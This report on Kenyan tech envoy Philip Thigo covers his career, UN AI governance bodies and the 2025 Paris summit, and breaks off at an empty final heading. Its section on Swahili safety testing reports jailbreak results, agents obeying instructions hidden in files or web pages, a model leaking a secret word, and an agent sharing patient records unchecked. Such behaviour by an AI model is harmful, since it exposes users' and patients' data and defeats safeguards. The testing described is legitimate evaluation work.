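# Philip Thigo on AI Governance for Kenya and the Global South

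## Who Philip Thigo is and how they came to AI policy

Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, argues that poorer countries need a part in writing the rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Thigo says they also need the data, computing power, energy, skills and finance to build AI themselves. In TelecomTV's March 2026 interview *Kenya's tech envoy outlines AI strategy for developing nations*, held at a Huawei forum in Barcelona, Thigo combined the two demands, saying that an envoy has to negotiate "not just for voice, but for opportunity".

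The Global South means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Thigo also calls it the "global majority", since most of the world's people live there. The AI divide is the gap between countries that have the data, computing power, skills and money to build and use AI and countries that do not. Thigo gave figures for this divide in *Who gets to build AI*, a 2025 interview with Rutkowska for Apolitical, a network for public servants that put Thigo on its Government AI 100 list in 2025 and 2026. Thigo said that only 24% of people in Eastern Africa had an internet connection, compared with 42% in Kenya, and that more than 600 million Africans had no electricity. *Kenya launches TechPlomacy connective to champion inclusive digital future*, by Daniele, reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, put Africa's share of the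 world's data centre capacity at under 1%.

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is expensive. This is one reason Thigo doubts that Africa can leapfrog in AI the way it did in telephones, when people got mobile phones without ever having a landline. He told Rutkowska that it makes no economic sense for every country to buy its own compute, and that countries should look for ways to share it.

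In Tech Talk Africa's *How To Become A Builder Not Just A User*, a 2026 podcast, Thigo described AI as a "stack" of five layers (compute, data, talent, use cases and models) and said that most investors were putting their money into models. Much of his practical programme follows from this view. A country that cannot hope to produce a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may still have something to gain or sell in the other four layers.

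### Civic technology in Nairobi

Thigo came to AI from civil society. As a young volunteer at a UN conference in 2000, Thigo registered delegates faster than anyone else. The head of an organisation noticed and offered Thigo a first job in Tunisia, a story Thigo told in Mwanaspoti's *Philip Thigo's journey from Kibera to global tech*. After eight years away, Thigo gave up the career in Tunisia and returned to Kenya without a job, just after the violence that followed the disputed election of December 2007.

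By 2011 Thigo was working in the innovation programme of the Social Development Network, a civil society organisation in Nairobi. The most direct account of the work there is Benetech's *Kipp and Philip of the Social Development Network in east Africa*, a blog post from an American non-profit that makes software for human rights groups. It covers three tools:

- The Budget Tracking Tool let people find out how much money the government had budgeted for their own area. A resident could then, at least in principle, hold the figure against the road or the school that the money was meant to pay for.
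- Huduma, Swahili for "service", let people complain about public services. The example in the post is someone who goes to a clinic and finds that it does not have the drug they need.
- Uchaguzi, Swahili for "election", let people report what they saw around a vote. The network ran it with Ushahidi, a Kenyan non-profit whose software gathers reports from the public and puts them on a map. The two groups had used it for Kenya's recent referendum and were preparing it for the next general election, with the violence of the previous one in mind. The network had also done a similar project in Tanzania and Uganda.

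Thigo co-founded the first two and co-created the third, according to *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo*, an official biography from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). Benetech's writer was a sympathetic visitor who heard about the tools over dinner, and gives no figures for how many people used them or how often an official acted on a complaint. The post is therefore weak evidence of the tools' effect, but good evidence of their purpose. The budget tool gave citizens information from the state, and the other two passed information from citizens to the state.

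### Open government

Thigo later moved into government as senior adviser on data and open government in the Office of the Deputy President. Open Government Partnership's *Philip Thigo* also lists Thigo as Kenya's point of contact for the Partnership, an international initiative in which governments and civil society groups jointly write action plans with specific commitments to openness. William Ruto was deputy president from 2013 until becoming president in September 2022, and it seems likely that Thigo's later appointments under Ruto grew out of this period. Thigo has also worked outside government, as founding director for Africa at Arizona State University's Thunderbird School of Global Management.

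Kenya's record on open data in those years was poor after an early start. In 2011 the government launched a national portal for public data, the second in Africa. By the time it drew up its action plan for 2023 to 2027, the portal had been offline for several years. According to Open Government Partnership's *Open Data for Development*, this happened because no law required the portal and nobody had settled which institution should run it, which left it without domestic funding. The government does publish budget documents, but in formats that make the numbers hard to extract, so outside groups copy them out and sometimes introduce errors. On the 2022 Global Data Barometer, an international comparison, Kenya scored 30 for its capability to create, manage and use data, against a global average of 49. The current plan promises a new budget data portal and a change in the law. The Partnership's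 reviewers rated its potential as modest, partly because they expected political and financial obstacles to carrying it out.

This history matters for the AI argument because data is first on Thigo's list of what poorer countries lack. Thigo told Rutkowska that the global majority has large gaps in the data needed to train AI for health, farming or education. Thigo was blunter about Kenya on Tech Talk Africa, saying that data protection law was not the obstacle to building models, because "We don't even know how to manage our data", a claim the portal's fate supports.

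### What carried over into the AI work

In 2022, shortly before a regional meeting of the Open Government Partnership in Marrakech, Thigo gave the Partnership an interview, *Faces of Open Government*. It records his views from before his AI appointments. Several of its ideas reappear in 2025 and 2026, usually with a different meaning.

Participation is the clearest example. In 2022 Thigo said that governing was no longer for governments alone, and wanted law and policy to guarantee measurable public participation. On Tech Talk Africa in 2026, Thigo described technology diplomacy as a move from "multilateralism to multi-stakeholder", that is, from talks among states to talks that include others. Both statements include groups outside government, but in 2022 these were citizens and communities, who might for instance help manage health and education services, while in 2026 they were mostly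 companies. Thigo argued that a government has to deal with the platforms much as it would deal with another country, because TikTok has 17 million users in Kenya, the platforms shape opinion and behaviour, and their community rules are sometimes stronger than national law.

Thigo also spoke of "an era of diminished trust" in both interviews. In the first, Thigo's remedy was for governments to treat citizens with respect and talk to them. In the second, Thigo gave distrust as a reason people fear AI and put off using it. Between the two interviews, Thigo told Rutkowska that Kenya's team starts from inclusivity and trust in international talks on AI and only then takes up safety and security. That order seems to reflect Thigo's background in open government.

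Thigo's position on public data has moved further. In the 2022 interview, open data is one of Kenya's commitments to its citizens. By 2026 Thigo wanted Kenya to work out what data is worth, counting its social value, its commercial value and the cost of producing it, so that holders would know what to release free and what to charge for. This is very different from a portal where everything is free. Thigo gave the example of mobile phone masts, which collect weather data so that they can boost their signal in heavy rain. Operators could share that data at no extra cost to warn people about floods.

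In the 2022 interview, Thigo comes closest to AI policy when he asks "how can we govern the technologies themselves" without making society more unequal. He is referring to inequality within a society, whereas the later interviews mostly concern inequality between countries. He does not discuss compute, energy, or poor countries bargaining with rich ones. AI comes up only in passing, when he remarks that governments might use predictive analytics to anticipate what citizens need.

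Thigo claims a stronger link than this. In 2026, on becoming an ambassador for the green technology programme run by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, Thigo told the agency that the focus had "remained consistent" from the early civic platforms to the present work on sovereign AI (roughly, a country's ability to build, run and govern AI on its own terms). The 2022 interview supports this for participation and trust, but not for the demand that poorer countries be able to build AI. An interview about open government is unlikely to mention data centres, so the omission proves little, but the claim of continuity on that point then rests on Thigo's own word.

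The phrase "outsourcing intelligence" does the most to connect Thigo's later ideas. Thigo told WIPO that developing countries used to export raw materials and import finished goods, and now they may export data and import finished intelligence. By August 2026 Thigo was also applying the idea to people's reliance on machines, warning Kenyans in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that they were "outsourcing our lives and our brains". Thigo named the loss of human agency as the first of three risks, along with child safety and exclusion. A country that built its own models could end its dependence on imported intelligence but make its people more dependent on machines.

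### The envoy's post

Thigo was advising President Ruto by October 2023, when the UN Secretary-General appointed Thigo to the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Nairobi News' *Rachel Ruto's employee speaks after landing top UN Artificial Intelligence position* includes some of Thigo's early views on AI rules, which were modest and practical. One proposal was to watermark ChatGPT's output so that teachers could tell when pupils had used it.

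The envoy's post followed five months later. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* dates it to March 2024, and press coverage from the time confirms this. Kenyans.co.ke's *Ruto Nominates Ezra Chiloba and UDA Allies for Ambassadorial Jobs* (2024) dates the statement from State House, the president's office, to 8 March. The full list in Nation's *Ezra Chiloba makes comeback as Ruto appoints diplomats* names only Thigo under "Special Envoy". The president sent the names of ambassadors, high commissioners and permanent representatives to the National Assembly for approval. He appointed the others, including Thigo, directly. The envoy's post therefore seems to depend more on the president's confidence than an ambassador's does.

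The special envoy post sits in both the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, according to Opoku. CIO Africa's *Of Kenya's First Special Envoy On Technology* lists the duties as advising the presidency, supporting the technology industry and bringing people together around Kenya's digital plans. *Kenya at the Forefront of Global Tech Diplomacy*, from Kenya's Delegation to UNESCO, is more specific about the diplomatic aims, which are to influence international norms on AI, data and cybersecurity, train diplomats who understand technology, and attract partners who will help pay for infrastructure and skills.

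Kenya's Ministry of Foreign and Diaspora Affairs later added technology diplomacy to its written policy. Its *Sessional Paper No. 1 of 2025* (2025), a statement of foreign policy for debate in Parliament, made science, technology and innovation diplomacy one of eight focus areas. Musalia Mudavadi, the foreign minister, later said that the paper puts technology diplomacy "at the core" of Kenya's international engagement, which somewhat overstates its place among the eight. He was speaking at the launch of the TechPlomacy Connective, a forum Thigo led for officials, companies and civil society groups. Lusige (2025) reported the launch in July 2025 in *Kenya unveils TechPlomacy Connective to lead global AI governance*.

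The envoy is supposed to represent Kenya abroad, while domestic policy belongs on paper to the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, usually called the ICT ministry. The ministry launched the national AI strategy in March 2025, and its officials run the effort to put digital systems into the public service, which Kilonzo describes in *State unveils sweeping reforms to embed digital systems in public service*.

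In practice the division is loose. The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026), which covers a single month, describes some ordinary diplomacy, such as a meeting with Denmark's technology ambassador about access to AI chips and talks with Italy about an AI summit in Kenya. It also describes domestic work. The office ran a session for senior Cabinet staff on using AI in executive decisions, Thigo lectured the leadership of the Kenya Defence Forces, and a planning meeting cut a list of 40 possible AI projects to 17 to put the national strategy into effect.

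Thigo's influence at home has limits, however. When the host of Tech Talk Africa asked about a draft AI bill then circulating in Kenya, Thigo replied, "I don't know where that bill came from". The bill had apparently come as a surprise, even though AI was the envoy's own subject. Thigo added that the bill was not part of the government's plan, which ran from principles to a strategy to a policy, and that it was too early for a binding law. Thigo called that plan "our strategy", though the ministry had launched it.

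There is also a tension in the job, because Thigo negotiates with technology companies over how they behave in Kenya while asking the same companies to invest there. Thigo told TelecomTV that the pitch to them is that the global majority may not pay well now but is a stock worth holding for the future. Thigo would probably say that the two tasks help each other, having described regular contact in the podcast interview as the way to keep disputes from turning into confrontation. That may be true, but a government that badly wants a company's data centre is in a weaker position to set terms for the company.

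In the same TelecomTV interview Thigo said, "I'm the only tech envoy in Africa", and concluded that he had a duty to speak for the continent as well as for Kenya. His claim to be the only one held for about four months at most, because South Africa has since named Mariéme Jamme its special envoy for technology and AI. ITWeb's *SA appoints special envoy for AI and tech* (2026) reported the appointment on 7 July 2026, shortly after it was announced at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. Jamme's post is honorary and non-executive, and was announced by the department for women, youth and persons with disabilities, whereas Thigo has an office attached to the presidency. Her appointment does not affect the claim in Internet Governance Forum's *Ambassador Philip Thigo* that Kenya's was the first such role in Africa. Thigo also chairs the board of iamtheCODE, a movement Jamme founded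 and runs that teaches coding and AI skills to women and girls.

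## The UN advisory body on AI and the institutions that followed

Thigo began working on international AI policy on a UN committee, before he became envoy. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed the committee, called the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in October 2023 to analyse how countries might govern AI together and to recommend what the UN should do. The idea came from a 2020 UN plan for digital cooperation. The members had until the summer of 2024 to report, in time for a UN summit that September.

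Some sources count 38 members and others 39. Business Today's *Kenyan Technology Expert Appointed to UN Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence* reports 38 members, 20 women and 18 men from 33 countries, and says that Amandeep Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, sat with them as a permanent member from the UN staff. With Gill, the total is 39. The African members besides Thigo included Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of South Africa, Mohamed Farahat of Egypt and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia. James Manyika, a Google executive born in Zimbabwe, was one of two co-chairs.

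Responding to his appointment, Thigo said AI could help with food security, climate change, disease and poverty "while posing risks to human existence", according to The Star's *Public Policy Expert Philip Thigo appointed to UN advisory body on AI* (2023). Guterres was more guarded about the danger. When he launched the body, he warned that malicious uses of AI could undermine trust and democracy, but he declined to enter into "a host of doomsday scenarios", Nairobi News reported.

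Members served as individuals and did not represent their governments or employers. Their final report was a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse all of it, so it does not reliably show what Thigo thought about any one point.

### What the Advisory Body found and proposed

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven earlier initiatives to govern AI outside the UN, including the G7 and G20 statements on AI and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The best-known finding in its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is that seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all seven initiatives, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 were 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in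 Eastern Europe. None were in the Western group.

The choice of sample raises the count of 118 excluded countries. The sample includes the G7 and G20, whose membership is closed, and omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every country adopted, as well as regional work such as the African Union's. The finding is still fair evidence that most poorer countries took no part in writing the texts produced by the countries with the leading AI companies. Kenya was not one of the 118 because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so it had already partly left the group of excluded countries that Thigo speaks for.

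The members called this a representation gap and named two others. One was a coordination gap, because separate initiatives could divide the world between incompatible sets of rules and no UN agency covered AI as a whole. The other was an implementation gap, because promises about AI often came without funding or accountability.

The report, published in September 2024, contained seven recommendations. Days later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that includes AI. They included some of the recommendations in the Compact and weakened others.

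| Recommendation | Problem behind it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Governments know much less about AI than the companies that build it | In the Compact; 40 members began work in February |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Most countries had no forum on AI rules | In the Compact; meets once a year, first in July |
| Standards exchange | 117 AI standards by mid-2024, with no agreed definition of words such as "fairness" | The Compact asks standards bodies to cooperate |
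| Capacity development network | Officials and researchers lack training, compute and data | Over 20 countries had nominated centres by July |
| Global fund for AI | Some countries cannot pay for these things without help | A $3 billion target, but no fund as of July |
| Global data framework | No common rules for training data, and little data from much of the world | The Compact provides for a working group on data governance generally |
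| AI office in the UN Secretariat | UN agencies work on AI separately | A UN office for digital technology in general does much of this work |

The members also considered whether the world needs a new international agency for AI and decided against one for the time being. They thought the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency was weak. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the members expected neither to be true of AI weapons. They listed conditions for reconsidering: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. This reasoning is in some tension with their warning, in the same passage, that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late. To address that risk, they wanted the scientific panel to monitor for threats.

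### Thigo's argument at the UN in May 2025

ECOSOC held a special meeting on AI in May 2025, between the adoption of the Compact and the creation of the new institutions. According to the UN's machine-generated transcript, Gill told the meeting that the Compact contained three AI commitments: a scientific panel, a global dialogue and financing for poorer countries. Thigo then spoke on stage with Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa.

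The moderator, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, asked how African AI projects could grow faster. Thigo answered that the talent was already there. He said Africa had more than 500 innovation hubs, and about 300,000 Kenyans and a million Nigerians were on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many of the researchers he met in Silicon Valley were also African. He wanted their work to benefit the continent, which would require electricity, cheaper compute, and internet access that people use for learning and building as well as for social media. He said it made no sense for an African innovator to pay the same for compute as someone in Silicon Valley or London. Opp replied that Africans pay much more and get a slower connection.

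The rest of Thigo's argument was about trust, which he thought people neglected when they talked about AI safety, security and inclusion. He said trust comes from participation and from results. He argued that the people AI affects must help to build it, or Africans will keep hearing about bias without being able to correct it. And if people do not see AI improving health, food supplies or education, he asked, "why would we trust it?"

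These two accounts can lead to different policies. An imported system that worked well would earn trust through its results, even if no African had helped design it. Local participation would be the only reason to trust a Kenyan model that worked badly. Thigo seems to assume that good results and local participation go together. They may well do so for language, since local speakers know things that a foreign developer does not. He proposed simple applications that would work in Africa's 2,000 or more languages and dialects, and told companies that this was a business opportunity.

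Adams put more weight on harm. She said AI was not in itself a force for equity, and that protecting systems from misuse became more urgent as they grew more complex and widely used. She wanted early-warning systems for AI safety that include all regions. Thigo did not return to the existential risks he had named in 2023.

Thigo offered governments less practical advice. When Croatia's delegate asked what member states could do, he said that exclusion from opportunity was the Global South's "burden of history" and called for leadership. His point about institutions was more useful. AI "can come and go", he said, so countries should modernise the institutions that the next technology will also need. Kenya's failed open data portal is a good example.

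### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the panel and the dialogue. The General Assembly created both in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the adoption date as 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 for three years (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). They assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and report once a year. In remarks on the appointments, Guterres (2026) said that the panel's work would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. The panel bears more directly than any other part of the UN process on the information gap between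 governments and AI companies, because a ministry with no AI specialists can at least read the same assessment as everyone else.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alongside another UN conference in Geneva or New York. Its subjects, listed in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, range from safety and human rights to open-source AI and gaps in capacity between countries. Companies, academics and civil society groups attend along with governments. The Dialogue is not a regulator and cannot make binding decisions, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out. Some developing countries had wanted it to do more. At the ECOSOC meeting, Colombia's delegate asked for a dialogue that would lead governments to negotiate policy measures.

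The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN has 193 members, so well over 80 of the 118 countries that had been in none of the earlier initiatives must have attended. The Dialogue has gone a long way towards closing the representation gap in attendance.

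It is harder to say what the countries gained by attending. The Scientific Panel presented a preliminary report, in which it warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of four points on which they saw views converging. One of these, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is that gaps in compute, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. This is very close to Thigo's own view, but the summary is the co-chairs' account of a discussion and does not commit any state to action.

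The United States also seems unlikely to let the Dialogue become anything stronger. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. At the same session President Trump dismissed any international control of AI as "a globalist scheme" and promised to encourage the technology.

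### Kenya's part

William Kabogo, Kenya's ICT minister, made the country's best-documented contribution in Geneva. He announced that Kenya would join a new coalition on children's rights and AI, which France, Spain and UNICEF launched at the Dialogue. Seventeen states, including Brazil, Japan and Kenya, supported the coalition at its launch, according to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya joins Spain, EU and France in push to protect children* reported that Kenya pledged to support efforts to detect AI-generated child abuse material and to strengthen online safety. Kabogo also said that protection should not depend on a child's language, location or access to technology, according to Dawan Africa's *Kenya joins global coalition to protect children from AI risks* (2026).

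Kenyan coverage has sometimes given the country too large a role. Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, wrote that Kenya co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact negotiations with Sweden, but Sweden's co-facilitator at the end of those talks was Zambia. Kenya was more prominent at the Dialogue's launch at the General Assembly in September 2025. Korir Sing'oei, the senior civil servant at Kenya's foreign ministry, chaired the launch and credited the ICT ministry and Thigo, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future*.

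### The fund and the capacity network

The recommendations that needed money have moved most slowly. The Advisory Body wanted a fund that would "put a floor under the AI divide" by paying for shared compute, data sets and testing tools. It was careful not to promise the most advanced compute, which even rich countries struggle to get. None of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. Gill told ECOSOC that all of Africa had fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units, the chips used for training, while Meta alone had more than 250,000.

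In the Compact, member states asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" (UN, *Objective 5.9*) instead of creating the fund. He submitted a report on these in 2025. Its aim was for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In a later speech published by the UN, Guterres said the options included philanthropic money, loans on easy terms, computing credits and shared regional centres. Kabogo supported the voluntary approach on Kenya's behalf.

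In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres named a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. The UN's *Setting the Scene* records him telling the Geneva meeting in July that he would "shortly" send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. Nearly two years after the Advisory Body's report, states were still waiting for a formal proposal. In the same speech, Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure during the previous year at almost half a trillion dollars. Even a full $3 billion would be about 0.6% of that, so the fund could help researchers and public services but could do little to change who owns the world's compute.

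The capacity network is a little further along. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Nominating a centre is a small commitment, though, and is little evidence that researchers in other countries can use it. In Geneva, UN agencies also presented an enlarged online directory of their AI work, with a section on training and fellowships. The coordination gap of 2024 remained, as only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body, according to a UNESCO official speaking in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

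### Two UN resolutions on AI

Kenya co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States led and the Assembly adopted in March 2024. The resolution supports safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and calls for the protection of human rights throughout an AI system's life. Like other resolutions of this kind, it does not bind states.

Nyambura (2024), in *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list*, credits Thigo with a "key role" in the resolution's adoption. He had been envoy for only about two weeks when it passed, though he may have worked on it earlier as a presidential adviser. By Mills's count, Kenya was one of more than 120 co-sponsors, so co-sponsorship alone is weak evidence of influence.

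Kenya has a much stronger claim to credit for the resolution on AI's environmental effects that the UN Environment Assembly adopted in December 2025, because Kenya proposed it. The assembly includes all UN member states and directs the work of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which is based in Nairobi. The resolution was the UN's first on the subject, and *Kenya takes global lead as Amb. Philip Thigo champions Africa's role* (Orwongo, 2025) describes Thigo's leadership as pivotal.

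The resolution requires work from UNEP, but it does not oblige any government to regulate data centres or any company to disclose or reduce its electricity and water use. In June 2026, Guterres was still asking companies to voluntarily publish their full environmental footprint and run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

Sally Radwan, UNEP's chief digital officer, told a session in Geneva that UNEP was acting on the mandate and invited others to help. According to the UN's transcript, she wanted shared methods for measuring AI's whole environmental footprint, from mining and manufacturing to water, electricity and discarded equipment. Radwan argued that sustainable AI is affordable AI, because smaller models and efficient equipment suit countries that cannot afford waste. That argument is convenient for Kenya, which wants to limit AI's environmental costs while attracting data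 centres.

Radwan pointed out that the environment was missing from the session's list of subjects. The General Assembly set that list in August 2025, four months before Kenya's resolution passed, so the omission does not count against the resolution. She asked for the environment to be on the agenda when the Dialogue meets again, in New York in May 2027.

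## The AI safety network and the 2025 Paris summit

In November 2024, two months after UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, Kenya joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models. The network first met in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Kenya was the only African member.

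Thigo, who led the Kenyan delegation, told the plenary that the network would foster approaches to safety that "ensure the benefits of innovation are accessible to all nations", as Mabonga reported in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. He added that it would help avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Both remarks concern access and growth more than any particular danger, though state media quoted only a few sentences.

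The technical sessions covered fake or AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and risk assessment for advanced systems. According to KBC, the members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve people outside government.

A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported in December 2025 that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The membership has not changed, and the UK AI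 Security Institute still lists Kenya among the ten members. They have since published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated testing, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The new name suits Kenya's contribution fairly well, because its published work in the network has been on measurement.

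### Testing AI in Swahili

That work appears in two joint tests. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The participating institutes translated these into nine languages, in some cases only in part. Singapore's institute then ran them on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human annotators judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and the Kenyan team did this for Swahili.

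Averaged across languages, the annotators accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Acceptance rates in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate. On jailbreaking in Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The gap between the two models in Swahili reached 31 points in one category.

The Kenyan team's examples are more informative than the averages. In one case, a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. In another, a model gave some of the steps for an illegal act before adding that the act was illegal. Some answers mixed Swahili with English, and others were entirely in English. The testers also used a third model to mark the answers, and it classified a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

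Singapore ran the prompts only once in most languages, few people checked the answers, and some translated prompts still contained references from another culture, such as Japanese media figures. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave in Swahili. The examples are still good evidence that Swahili speakers notice failures an automated marker misses.

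The later test examined agents, which are AI models that use tools such as email or a browser to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents simulated tools and looked for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the rest came from existing public collections. The Kenyan team also annotated the Swahili results, which are below.

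| What the agent faced in Swahili | Safe behaviour | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asking for something harmful | Refuse | 33% | 13% |
| A harmless request, with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page | Do the task and ignore the instruction | 79% | 32% |
| A harmless request that was vague or risky to carry out | Ask for details, or leave out sensitive data | 72% | 28% |
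| All tasks | | 51% | 20% |

The two agents together passed 35% of the Swahili tasks, about the average for all nine languages tested, so they were unsafe in general and not especially so in Swahili. Some failures were technical, such as when an agent looked for a file that did not exist. Others were more worrying, such as when the larger model shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

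The difference between the models matters for Thigo's programme because a Kenyan start-up or ministry with little money is more likely to use a small open model, which was much less safe in this test. The small open model also failed to answer in Swahili about a quarter of the time. Because the test included only one model of each kind, the cause could be size, openness or something else. Still, the results suggest that cheaper access to AI can come with weaker protection.

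The Kenyan team recommended paying for more Swahili-speaking annotators. Its figures support this, since the automated judges disagreed with the human annotators on almost 40% of Swahili tasks.

### What Kenya agreed to in Paris

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. There seems to be no public recording or transcript of Thigo speaking there. The best guide to his position is *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* (2025), an article he wrote afterwards with Kabogo, the ICT minister, published by Nation.Africa. It is a joint government article, so it presents Kenya's official line and reflects Thigo's own view only indirectly.

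Thigo and Kabogo wrote that three principles had guided Kenya at the summit:

- Local relevance: AI should meet the specific needs of Kenyan communities, such as better healthcare and higher farm yields.
- Inclusivity: all Kenyans should be able to benefit, whatever their social or economic position.
- Sustainability: AI should do as little environmental harm as possible and help to meet the UN's development goals.

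Safety is not one of the three. They brought it up when they mentioned the safety network, describing Kenya's role as testing for bias and improving accuracy in Swahili. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

In Paris, Kenya endorsed the Paris Charter on Public Interest AI and the summit's main declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet. The charter commits its supporters to openness, accountability and participation in how AI develops. The statement's signatories put access to AI and reducing digital divides first among their priorities, and stressed the need to help developing countries build AI capacity. The statement was close to what Thigo had been asking for, but it does not require anyone to fund these goals.

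Thigo and Kabogo overstated the support for the statement when they wrote that over 100 countries had endorsed it. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, "over 100 countries" is the number with participants at the summit. The list of signatories has 60 names: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, but the other eight members of the safety network did. Seven African countries signed, including Kenya, which is more than belong to the network.

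They also overstated Kenya's role in the network by writing that it was "leading efforts to test AI models for bias" and to improve them in languages such as Swahili. The paper that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that same week names Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders of the language test. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names the same three leaders and lists Kenya among the other participants. Kenya led the Swahili part of the test, and Swahili was the only African language included. Bias was not one of the test's five categories.

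The best-funded commitment was Current AI, a partnership to fund AI that serves the public. Thigo and Kabogo reported an initial investment of $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years to widen access to good data sets, promote open-source tools and make AI systems more transparent and accountable. Kenya was one of nine founding members of what appears to be the same initiative, alongside Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The target is not far below the $3 billion Guterres later named for the UN's AI fund, and Current AI had some of its money from the start. Thigo and Kabogo did not say how much Kenya would contribute or might receive.

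The Kenyan delegation also talked to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Thigo and Kabogo wrote that OpenAI had committed to work with Kenyan technology hubs and start-ups on access to AI tools, training and expanding local projects. Because this is only the Kenyan side's account and it gives no budget, timetable or names of partners, it is better evidence of what Kenya wanted from OpenAI than of what OpenAI had promised.

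Some people thought the summit had neglected safety. The statement's signatories praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but added no new limits on dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

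### Inclusivity before safety

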